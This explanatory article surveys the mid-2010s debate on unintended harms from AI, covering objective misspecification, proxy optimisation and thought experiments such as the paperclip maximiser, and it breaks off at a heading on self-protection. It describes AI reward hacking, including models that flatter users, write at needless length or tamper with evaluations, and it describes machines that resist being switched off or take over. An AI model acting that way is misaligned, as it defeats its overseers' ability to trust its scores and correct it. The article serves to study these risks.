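# Unintended consequences of autonomous machines and superintelligence: the arguments of the mid-2010s

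## The mid-2010s debate and its basic terms

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do harm that nobody wanted even when every part of it works. Computer scientists and philosophers had discussed this possibility for decades. Between 2014 and 2016 the discussion spread to newspapers, parliaments and the general public, usually in connection with superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more capable than any person.

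The same mechanism appears in small and harmless programs. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described one in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, December 2016). OpenAI, a research company then a year old, had trained a program to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players try to finish the course ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets beside the route, not for progress along it. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with good racing, so they trained the program to collect points. It found a lagoon where three targets reappear after a boat knocks them over, and it circled there, timing each turn to hit them as they came back. Although the boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, the program scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

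### Agents, objectives and autonomy

The boat program is an *agent*: a system that chooses actions according to how well it expects them to serve a goal. Economists gave this idea its usual mathematical form. A *utility function* U gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better outcomes, and the agent picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and the sum runs over all outcomes. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013) explained the calculation with Israel's Iron Dome missile defence in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* and its companion posts. Each interception uses two $50,000 missiles, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. If the rocket has one chance in a thousand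 of doing $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $10,000. That is less than the $100,000 an interception costs, so a system that counts only money would not launch. At one chance in fifty, the expected loss is $200,000, and the system would launch.

No real machine does this calculation in full. Omohundro estimates that perfect planning over N steps, with S possible observations and A possible actions at each step, takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N calculations. For ten steps, with ten possible observations and ten possible actions at each, that is about 10^21 calculations. Real systems approximate the ideal, so being an agent is a matter of degree.

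The *objective* is the formal goal that designers build into a system or train it to pursue. In CoastRunners, it was the score. OpenAI used *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. An objective is *misspecified* when it differs from what its designers wanted. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system scores well in a way that defeats the objective's purpose.

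An *autonomous system* selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Autonomy is distinct from agency. A route planner that compares thousands of roads and then waits for the driver's consent is an agent with no autonomy, while an automatic door has autonomy but hardly any agency. Amodei, Olah and colleagues wrote in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that systems which only make recommendations can do relatively little harm, whereas a machine in direct control of an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. Omohundro expected competition to remove people from such decisions anyway, because a trading program or a missile defence that waits for human approval loses to one that does not.

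People disagree about where autonomy begins. *Computers Gone Wild*, Bates's summary of a Harvard workshop in February 2016, reports that participants defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets independently. They disagreed about which existing weapons qualified, partly because some equipment that people would recently have called autonomous now seems ordinary to soldiers.

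Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher then at Oxford, defined *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition concerns only performance, so it leaves open whether such a machine would be conscious and what goals it would pursue. It excludes a program that beats everyone at one game but can do nothing else.

*Alignment* is the match between what a system pursues and what people want from it. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, still put "aligning" in quotation marks. They used law to illustrate why alignment is difficult. Nobody knew how to write a utility function that captured an entire legal code, and a literal version would have worked badly anyway, because legislators assume that the people who apply a law will interpret it case by case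 and already share a background of values, which a machine may lack.

### How the worry became public, 2014 to 2016

Alan Turing raised the worry in 1951, when he suggested that machines might eventually take control. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published his own warning in 1960. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design ever better machines.

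The debate reached a wider audience in 2014. In May, several well-known scientists used the release of a film to write a newspaper article on the subject. Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Britain in July, and the American edition followed in September. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be very hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Reviewers found the book difficult, but it reached seventeenth place on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books for August. That month Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

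In the first days of 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a young organisation concerned with *existential risk* (a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects), circulated an open letter at a conference in Puerto Rico. Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced it to the public on 11 January. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), is short and mild. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not ask for a ban, pause or regulation, and the letter does not use the words "superintelligence" or "extinction".

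*Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, reported that over 70 people signed the letter on the first day. By the time *AI Magazine* printed the letter that winter, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed, and the total has since passed 11,000. Newspapers led with Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, but most of the early signatories worked on AI. They included Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook; Tom Dietterich, the president of the field's main scientific association; the three founders of the London company DeepMind; and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the leading figures in neural networks.

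Signing the letter is weak evidence of what any of these people thought about superintelligence, because the text had to be modest enough for people with different views to sign. Bloomberg reported in February 2015 that Max Tegmark, the physicist who circulated the letter, had looked for common ground between people who saw an existential risk and people such as Oren Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was maligning the field.

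The research document attached to the letter, by Russell and colleagues, began with near-term subjects, among them unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. A section on the long term covered machines that resist being switched off and the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Russell and colleagues argued that a non-negligible probability of human-level AI was enough to justify this work, just as a homeowner buys insurance against a fire that will probably never happen. They also rejected the label "anti-AI", which critics had already attached to the agenda. The institute has since taken a stricter position. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, with more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

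Several events kept the subject in the news in 2016. In March DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one in Seoul. Many specialists had expected such a win to take another decade. AlphaGo owed part of its strength to reinforcement learning, and in June Amodei and colleagues sorted that method's failures into five types. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence issued its first report in September, and the White House and a committee of the British House of Commons published reports on AI in October.

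### What "unintended" means

A harm is unintended when the people responsible for a system neither aimed at it nor chose it as a means to something else. A simple test is whether their plan would have failed without the harm. The boat's failure to finish the race was unintended, because OpenAI's researchers would have been pleased to see it finish. By contrast, someone who writes a program to shut down a hospital's computers intends the harm, because their plan fails if the computers keep running.

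"Unintended" refers to the purposes of people, and a machine may persistently pursue a result they did not want, as the boat program did. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) makes this explicit for computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer on a person's behalf. It counts behaviour as unintended only if the behaviour departs from what the user would accept, violates a safety constraint, and arises from harmless instructions with no attacker involved. The definition excludes general mistakes by requiring that the agent's written reasoning, where researchers can see it, show a coordinated effort towards the harmful outcome. It also judges behaviour by the user's intentions, whereas the usual reference point in 2016 was the designer's. The designer and the user can want different things, so one may welcome a harm that the other did not intend.

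Writers can easily shift from "unintended" to "unexpected". Amodei and colleagues began their paper by defining an *accident* as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge from the poor design of AI systems. A few pages later they described it as a case in which a system designed for some task "produced harmful and unexpected results". The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, labels the boat race "unintentional", but its definition of that label depends on whether an outcome was expected. The race was both unintended and unexpected, so it gives no reason to choose between the definitions, though other cases do.

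### Misuse, bugs and social effects

Three neighbouring kinds of harm need separating from accidents, since they call for different remedies.

*Misuse* is harm that someone intends. In *Unethical Research*, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) divided the ways an AI system could become malevolent into those its designer intends and those its designer does not. They observed that most writing on AI safety dealt with bad design, and they knew of nothing published on how someone might deliberately build a dangerous system. They listed those who might try, including armies, governments, criminals and doomsday cults. Better objectives offer little protection against misuse, because the system's objective may already be exactly what its designer wants.

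People may not be able to tell from a finished AI system whether someone made it dangerous deliberately or by mistake. Pistono and Yampolskiy named several practices likely to produce a dangerous AI, such as connecting it to the internet without testing, giving it goals that nobody has vetted for side effects, and putting it in charge of nuclear weapons or financial markets. They expected ill-informed designers to do these things without malice, but a saboteur could also do them on purpose.

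Bugs are harder to separate from unintended consequences, because they are unintended too. Omohundro defined them as "unintended harmful behaviours of programs". One of his examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded shortly after take-off in June 1996 when its software tried to convert a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format that could not hold it. The explosion cost $500 million.

Russell and colleagues drew a finer distinction, between *verification* and *validity*. A proof that a system is correct has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Verification concerns whether the system meets ψ, and validity concerns whether a system that meets ψ behaves as people want. In an ordinary bug, the program departs from its requirements, and a programmer can find the fault by comparing the two. Russell and colleagues illustrate a failure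 of validity with a robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container and whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly dumps the dirt and sucks it up again. Because the robot meets its requirement, comparing the program with the requirement would not expose the problem. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. A more competent robot of this design would make the problem worse by dumping and collecting dirt faster.

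Real failures often fall on both sides of this line. The Ariane software had flown safely on the earlier Ariane 4, where the number always fitted, so part of the fault lay in φ, an assumption about the flight that no longer held on the new rocket. Writers of the period also drew the line in different places. Amodei and colleagues counted implementation errors in machine learning as accidents, and Pistono and Yampolskiy's unintentional class includes hardware failure. The debate's distinctive claim was about systems that work as built but pursue the wrong thing.

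Some harms cannot be traced to a single machine. If thousands of employers replace staff with software, people lose their jobs even though none of it has malfunctioned or been misused. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, called such risks *structural* and compared them to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. In their main example, AI helps states track one another's hidden missiles and submarines. Each state then fears losing its ability to retaliate, and in a crisis it feels pressure to strike first. Preventing malfunctions and misuse would not remove that pressure.

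The Harvard workshop covered these subjects in separate sessions on labour, algorithms in law, autonomous weapons and human-level AI, but actual events were harder to categorise. Participants blamed the "flash crashes" of 2010 and 2014, sudden collapses in financial markets, on a combination of technical flaws and malicious actors trying to manipulate the system.

Later attempts at classification had the same problem. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks described by other authors, classifies each risk by who or what causes it and whether they do so intentionally. Of the entries on disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, 68 percent attribute the risk to people acting intentionally. Among entries on risks from interacting AI systems, no combination of cause and intent accounts for more than 32 percent.

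Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to using such boundaries to decide what counts as safety research. They argue that the field should include any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy as well as catastrophe, and that each project should be judged on its merits. This is a reasonable complaint about status and funding, but the causal distinctions still hold, since an engineer can repair a reward function but not a labour market.

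### Omohundro's seven categories

Intention also figures in a ranking of harmful systems, from bad to worse, that Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*, proposed:

- *Sloppy* systems, whose designers meant them to be safe but made errors.
- *Simplistic* systems, whose designers meant no harm but overlooked harmful consequences.
- *Greedy* systems, with a utility function that rewards control of as much matter and energy as possible.
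- *Destructive* systems, with rewards for using up energy as fast as possible.
- *Murderous* systems, with rewards for destroying other systems.
- *Sadistic* systems, with rewards for thwarting the goals of others.
- *Sadoprolific* systems, with rewards for creating many other systems and then thwarting them.

Only the sloppy and simplistic systems are unintended by definition. The designer of a sloppy system thought about safety but got it wrong, while the designer of a simplistic one saw nothing to worry about, which was roughly the position of OpenAI's researchers with their boat. From "greedy" onwards, Omohundro sorts systems by the content of the utility function without saying how it got there. Someone could build a greedy system on purpose, or by carelessly using resources as a stand-in for something else.

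Omohundro thought the two ends of the list were close together. Once designs for powerful autonomous systems are widely available, he wrote, simple changes to a system's utility function would be enough to make it harmful. He also made the much stronger claim that most simple utility functions lead to harmful behaviour. This claim depends on his argument about the intermediate goals that almost any agent would acquire.

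### A harm foreseen but not wanted

Suppose a company releases a delivery robot that it expects to injure a few pedestrians each year, though it would much prefer that no one were hurt. The injuries are expected but unintended, so they count as accidents under the definition based on intention but not under the one based on expectation.

In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had deliberately switched off the emergency brake. They were under pressure to impress a new chief executive and feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They did not want anyone to die, but they knew they were making the car less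 safe.

The AI researcher David Krueger would not call this an accident. In the discussion of his post *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), he wrote, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He thought the word suggests an unpredictable event, when the real trouble is an obvious risk that people failed to take seriously. He also thought it hides the incentives that push developers to be less cautious.

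Several readers replied that, in ordinary usage, calling something an accident does not rule out blame. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes noted that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Another reader countered that road-safety specialists are abandoning the word "accident" because it does seem to excuse the driver. Seb Farquhar read Krueger as describing a category between accident and misuse, consisting of negligent but unintended events, which might even make up most of the existential risk.

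*TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI using a decision tree that treats whether a system's creators anticipated harm and whether they intended it as separate questions. It uses the term "willful indifference" for harm that they anticipate and accept as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.

Much of this quarrel is about connotation, and asking the two questions separately settles it. The delivery robot's injuries are unintended, foreseen and blameworthy. The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Research and testing help against harms that nobody expects. Uber's engineers already understood the purpose of an emergency brake, so preventing a repetition would take regulation, legal liability or a change in what their managers rewarded. The same holds for the largest harms under discussion. The founders of DeepMind signed the 2015 letter, and its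 attached research agenda described systems that resist being switched off. If a developer who had read that agenda later built such a system and lost control of it, they could hardly call the result unexpected, even though they did not intend it.

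## Objectives that leave out something people value

In the first standard argument, people give a machine an objective that leaves out something they care about, and the machine sacrifices that thing. Norbert Wiener presented an early version in a lecture to American scientists in December 1959, and *Science* published the lecture in May 1960.

### From Wiener to Russell

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began with checkers programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of learning, could beat the people who had written them. He concluded that machines could go beyond what their designers foresaw, and he worried most about their speed, because a machine may finish acting before a person understands what it is doing. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles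 before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's more serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins "on points" but destroys the country.

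Norbert Wiener advised that people who use a machine too fast to interrupt should be quite sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Speed matters here because the owner of a slow machine can notice the trouble a poor objective causes and correct it.

Stuart Russell put the argument into mathematical terms in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Suppose a machine can adjust n variables, but its objective depends on only k of them. Russell wrote that the machine, as it optimises, will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the old stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

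### The argument step by step

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A machine chooses its actions to score as highly as possible on a stated objective.
2. The objective omits at least one thing that people value.
3. The omitted thing competes with the objective for a limited resource, such as land, money, attention or water.
4. The machine optimises strongly: it has many options, and it keeps going as long as any of them would raise its score.
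5. Therefore the machine takes the resource away from the omitted thing until there is nothing left to take.

Concluding that people end up worse off requires a further premise about how much the omitted thing matters, because the gain might be worth the loss.

The claim that objectives omit things people value is well supported. Designers leave out what is hard to measure and what they don't think of. Economists have long studied the same problem in contracts, which never cover every circumstance because people make mistakes and because drafting and enforcement cost money. Courts usually fill the gaps, as they do with laws, but a machine that works only from its written objective has no such help.

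Suppose a machine controls ten units of water. It sends x units to crops and leaves y units in a river, so x + y = 10. Its objective is the harvest, which equals √x. The square root represents diminishing returns, since the first unit of water on a dry field adds more to the harvest than the tenth. People value the river as much as the harvest, so they care about √x + √y.

| Water to crops (x) | Water in the river (y) | The machine's objective, √x | What people value, √x + √y |
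|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.00 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The objective is highest in the last row of the table, so the machine gives all the water to the crops and the river runs dry. People would have chosen the even split. The last unit of water adds only 0.16 to the harvest and destroys 1.00 of the river's value to people. The machine makes this trade because the river has no weight in its objective, and would do so even for a gain of 0.0001.

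In the upper half of the table, the objective and the total rise together. A designer who tested the machine on dry fields would see a bigger harvest and happier people, and might reasonably conclude that the harvest was a good *proxy*, or measurable stand-in, for what people want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and a goal does not establish that maximising one will maximise the other.

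### How far the result generalises

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several attributes that people value, but a robot's objective depends on only some of them. People always prefer more of each attribute, and increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared budget. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective will be at its lowest possible level.

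The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has reached its highest-scoring state while some omitted attribute is still above its minimum. The robot could then lower that attribute slightly, spend the freed resources on something in its objective, and score higher, which contradicts the assumption.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends articles and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers rank content by revenue and engagement alone. In the model, overall value rises, levels off and then falls, and it eventually falls whichever two attributes the designers choose.

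Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depends heavily on their assumption that every good uses some of a shared budget, which guarantees that goods compete. The theorem shows what follows from this competition, but not how often the things people value compete in practice.

They also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this stronger theorem does not cover the ordinary case, because it does not apply if there is any limit to how bad things can get. A proxy can plainly do harm even in a world with such a limit. If an omitted attribute cannot fall very far, people may end up better off.

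In Neth's example, total value is the sum of two goods, happiness x and beauty y, and a budget requires 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Whether people should regret this depends on how well off they were before. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world began with 3 of each good, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it began with 2 of each.

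Neth therefore proposes a simpler test for any omitted good that the world now has at least a little of. If every possible world with the minimum of that good would be worse than the present one, maximising the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than doing nothing. The river passes this test for any starting split that gives some water to each side, because a world without the river is worth at most 3.16. Many other omitted goods probably pass too, such as clean air, since no amount of manufacturing would compensate for air that people cannot breathe.

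An objective that omits nothing can still go wrong if it misvalues a few outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that match human values in most states of the world and differ in a few. In one example, a machine controls two railway switches. People assign a value of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to turning one of them, depending on which, and 0 to turning both, which causes a crash. The machine assigns the same values to the first three states but 1.0 to the crash, so it crashes the trains.

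With 20 switches there are about a million possible states, and an error in just one of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cross and colleagues proved that if people regard no state as perfect, any error rate that permits even one wrong state also permits a catastrophic objective. This worst-case result shows that a test of average agreement cannot rule out disaster, but not that training is likely to produce the error that would cause one.

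### When the argument fails

Each of the premises can be false, and then the omitted good may survive.

Something the objective leaves out may survive because the objective depends on it. Suppose the river replenishes the groundwater under the fields, so that the harvest equals √(x × y). A machine that maximises this harvest splits the water evenly, at 5 and 5, although its objective gives the river no value of its own. Many things that people care about are connected in this way. A company that wants productive workers has some reason to keep them healthy, even if health doesn't appear in its accounts. But the river loses this protection if the machine finds that deep wells can replace the groundwater. More capable machines will presumably be better at finding substitutes.

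A modest target may also prevent the harm. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Russell's extreme values do not always follow. He imagined an AI that manufactures widgets. Conventional methods yield 10 widgets, efficient methods 15 and new inventions 30, while controlling the world's widget industry yields 10,000 and taking over the universe yields 10^60. An AI whose goal is to make as many widgets as possible has a reason to prefer the last option, but one with a target of exactly 15 can run an efficient factory and leave everything else alone.

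Armstrong then found a gap in this protection. Suppose the AI loses points according to the square of its distance from 15. Its expected score is

−(variance of the output) − (average output − 15)²

A factory that averages 15 widgets with a standard deviation of 2 has an expected score of −4. If the AI cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, the score improves to −0.01. The AI can therefore raise its score by building spare capacity, controlling its suppliers and keeping away people who might disrupt production. This keeps the number of widgets ordinary but pushes its variance towards an extreme. Bostrom had made a similar point in *Superintelligence*: an AI told to make a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had made them, so it would always have a reason to keep checking. A modest target therefore works only for a machine that also tolerates some uncertainty about meeting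 it. A household thermostat does, since it switches the heating off at 20 degrees and does nothing to guard against a draught.

The third remedy is weak optimisation. Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from some top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best. If every split in the water example is equally available, a quantilizer that picks from the best-scoring half sends between 5 and 10 units to the crops. On average, it produces a harvest of 2.73 and a total value of 4.22. The full maximiser produces a harvest of 3.16, but its total value is also only 3.16. If the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, its average total value drops to 3.75, so the benefit depends on how much performance its owners will give up.

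Strong optimisation does not always do harm. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers what happens as a system selects for higher and higher scores on a proxy for the true goal. If very large successes are more common than very large errors in the proxy, the highest scores still indicate real successes. As very large errors become more common, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful.

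People can also intervene by requiring a robot to leave unchanged every attribute that its objective omits. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, any gain in the robot's objective is then a real gain. But someone has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. The rule can also be very restrictive. If all ten units of water are already in use and the river must keep its share, the machine cannot give the crops any more.

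Their other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each step, people tell the robot to work on the attributes they currently care about most, and they revise the list before the robot goes too far. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Wiener had a similar worry about speed. The robot must also let people change its objective.

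Neth objects that this remedy requires people to measure every attribute, when they used a proxy because the attributes were hard to measure. He prefers the less demanding rule of stopping when things seem to be getting worse. That rule would have saved the river, but Wiener's factory owner found out six months too late for it to help him.

### Midas, the genie, the apprentice and the paperclip maker

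Most people met this argument in the mid-2010s through stories, and each story captures only part of it.

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold as well. The story illustrates omission well, because Midas cared about eating and his wish did not mention it. But nothing in the story searches through possible plans for producing gold, so it is a poor example of optimisation, and greater intelligence would have made no difference. Midas also discovers his mistake at his first meal, and in Ovid's version the god who granted the wish lets him undo it, whereas the argument is most worrying when the damage appears late or nobody can reverse it.

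The genie story adds an intelligent being that carries out the request. Russell had in mind a literal-minded genie, which grants the words of a wish and ignores its purpose. Many genies in literature are hostile instead. In the *Arabian Nights* tale of the fisherman, which Wiener offered as an example of literal-minded magic, the genie has sworn to kill whoever frees him, so better wording would not help. W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" suited Wiener's point better. In that story, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory, though a reader may still suspect that the paw is malicious.

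In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, described a wish that causes harm without malice, entirely because the request differs from what the person wants. He imagined an Outcome Pump, a mindless device that resets time until a specified outcome happens. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device also has a button for users who regret their wish, and it makes any future in which someone presses the button extremely unlikely. The man reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on him before he can press it.

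The sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to carry water and cannot make it stop. Wiener used the story to illustrate lost control, arguing that the boy might have drowned if he had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library. But the broom repeats one task and does not look for better ways to do it. The apprentice's objective is also adequate for the first few buckets. He lacks a way to end the task, and in the story his master comes home and stops the broom.

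The best-known example is Bostrom's paperclip maker, which he described in 2003 and again in *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence is told to make as many paperclips as possible and, in the version that *Superintelligence Safety* (2019) summarises, converts the whole observable universe into paperclips. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (January 2016) calls it the canonical example of how well-meaning programmers could produce a dangerous machine. It closely fits the numbered argument, since the goal is harmless in itself but omits everything else, and people lose because they occupy matter and energy that the machine could use.

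Readers who take the paperclip story as a literal forecast misunderstand it. The story also assumes that a machine could become powerful enough to overcome all human resistance, and that it could be highly intelligent while having no goal except making paperclips. The argument that an objective can leave out something people value supports neither assumption.

Bostrom used the term *perverse instantiation* for cases in which a machine satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that violates its designers' intentions. In one of his examples, people ask a machine to make them smile and it paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. The goal itself is at fault, because "smile" is a poor description of happiness. Writers often confuse this problem with that of the paperclip maker, which produces the paperclips its designers wanted but harms things its goal did not mention. A longer list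 of goals might help with the paperclip maker, whereas the smile machine needs a better definition of happiness.

Bostrom also described a "false utopia", an outcome that people might approve of even though they had permanently lost something essential to human flourishing. This case is harder to guard against because nobody in it would ask for the machine to be stopped.

### Would an intelligent machine know what people meant?

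Many readers of these stories object that a machine clever enough to take over the world would surely understand that nobody wanted this. Richard Loosemore, a computer scientist at Wells College in New York State, developed the objection in a 2014 symposium paper, *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. He argued that the popular disaster scenarios are logically incoherent, and that a machine built as they describe would probably detect the flaw in its own design. The title refers to a scenario from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical in the brain's reward system. Loosemore found it absurd that a machine could be superbly intelligent about everything else and fail to notice that this plan contradicts what its makers intended.

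The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related objection in a conversation with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell* (2020). He called the scenarios "self-refuting". He said engineers do not build even simple products around a single goal. A car has to go fast, but it also has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He argued that a machine that pursued one goal regardless of all other effects would be unintelligent by definition, and that nobody would give it control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it first.

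Pinker's description of ordinary engineering is fair, but his example of the catalytic converter also supports the other side. Car makers sold vehicles without converters for most of a century and fitted them widely in the United States only in the 1970s, after smog had become a serious problem and Congress had passed an emissions law. The car's design had not accounted for clean air, and people corrected this after they had seen the damage, while they still could.

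Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference, because together they amount to a ranking of possible futures, and the ranking will be wrong if it omits something people value. An objective with a thousand terms might still omit a million others. Nobody who lists human values mentions the colour of the sky, he said, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. He doubted that testing would be enough, since Intel had run billions of tests on its Pentium chip and still missed an arithmetic fault. He also called the paperclip example a thought experiment and said he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because people would probably get early warnings.

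Loosemore's point was about understanding, and none of this quite answers it. The usual answer is that a machine can understand what people meant without being motivated to do it. In the expected utility formula, learning what the designers intended changes the probabilities, P, because it improves the agent's predictions. It doesn't change the utilities, U, unless they refer to the designers' intentions. Similarly, a tax adviser can understand what parliament meant by a tax relief and still use the loophole.

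A commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, an online discussion of Loosemore's paper, argued that a machine can treat all its beliefs as uncertain and still have no way to conclude that its goal is a mistake. If its goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble certain training data, evidence that the programmers now regret choosing that goal is irrelevant to whether the chemistry matches the data.

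Loosemore's supporters reasonably answered that a designer could make the machine's goal refer to human intentions. For instance, the designer could tell it to be friendly and let it work out what "friendly" means as it learns English, so that its knowledge would shape its goal. This proposal is coherent, and it narrows the disagreement to the engineering question of whether anyone can build a machine whose goal depends on its own later understanding. Defenders of the original argument replied that a designer cannot ask a superintelligence for help with the code that first creates it.

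Russell came to favour a design of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he proposed machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. They begin uncertain about what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour, so they have a reason to be careful with anything whose value they do not know. One of the unsolved problems he listed is that a machine might find it easier to change people's preferences than to satisfy them.

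### What language models change

Both sides mostly imagined machines with a hand-written objective. The leading systems of 2025 and 2026 are language models, programs that learn from enormous quantities of text and are then trained further to make them useful. They usually interpret requests sensibly. If someone asks for the quickest way to empty a flat, a language model will suggest hiring a removal firm rather than burning the contents.

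This is good evidence against the idea that a machine would follow requests like a literal-minded genie. These models learned broadly what people want from what people have written, without anyone having to list human values for them, and they use that knowledge to fill the gaps in an ordinary request. Anyone who thought in 2014 that the hard part would be getting a machine to understand what people want was wrong.

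The same models are evidence against the idea that good behaviour follows from understanding. After its first stage of training, a model already contains a great deal of information about human wishes, but it mainly continues text. Developers train it further to make it a helpful assistant, and different training could make the same model write scams on request. The reply to Loosemore therefore holds for these systems. A model can contain information about what people want without acting on it, and training largely determines how that information affects its behaviour.

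A training objective can leave out things people value, just as a harvest target can. Cross and colleagues note that many developers train their models on people's rankings of answers, which capture human values only in part. People who rank answers reward what seems true and helpful, and may not notice when an answer is false or unhelpful. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) finds that a model can learn to look good to its evaluator, for example by writing at unnecessary length, flattering the user or tampering with the evaluation, and that such failures rarely look like a collapse in performance. Early in training, a higher score generally goes with better answers. Under stronger optimisation, the model moves towards unusual answers that the evaluator was poorly prepared to judge, and its score can rise while the quality of its answers falls.

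The argument about omissions applies less to what users type and more to the scores that developers use in training. A language model's answer to a question about irrigation will probably mention the river even if the question doesn't. If a developer then trains the model to manage the water and rewards it only for the harvest, the training will favour whatever behaviour gives the crops more water, even though the model will still contain information about the river.

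## Self-protection, resources and the off switch

A machine may also do harm while trying to keep itself working. Almost any task is easier for a machine that stays switched on, has plenty of resources and keeps the goal it started with. A machine that plans well may therefore pursue these things even though nobody told it to, and may come into conflict with people who want to stop it. Something that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, as money does for most people, is called an *instrumental goal*.

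### The chess robot

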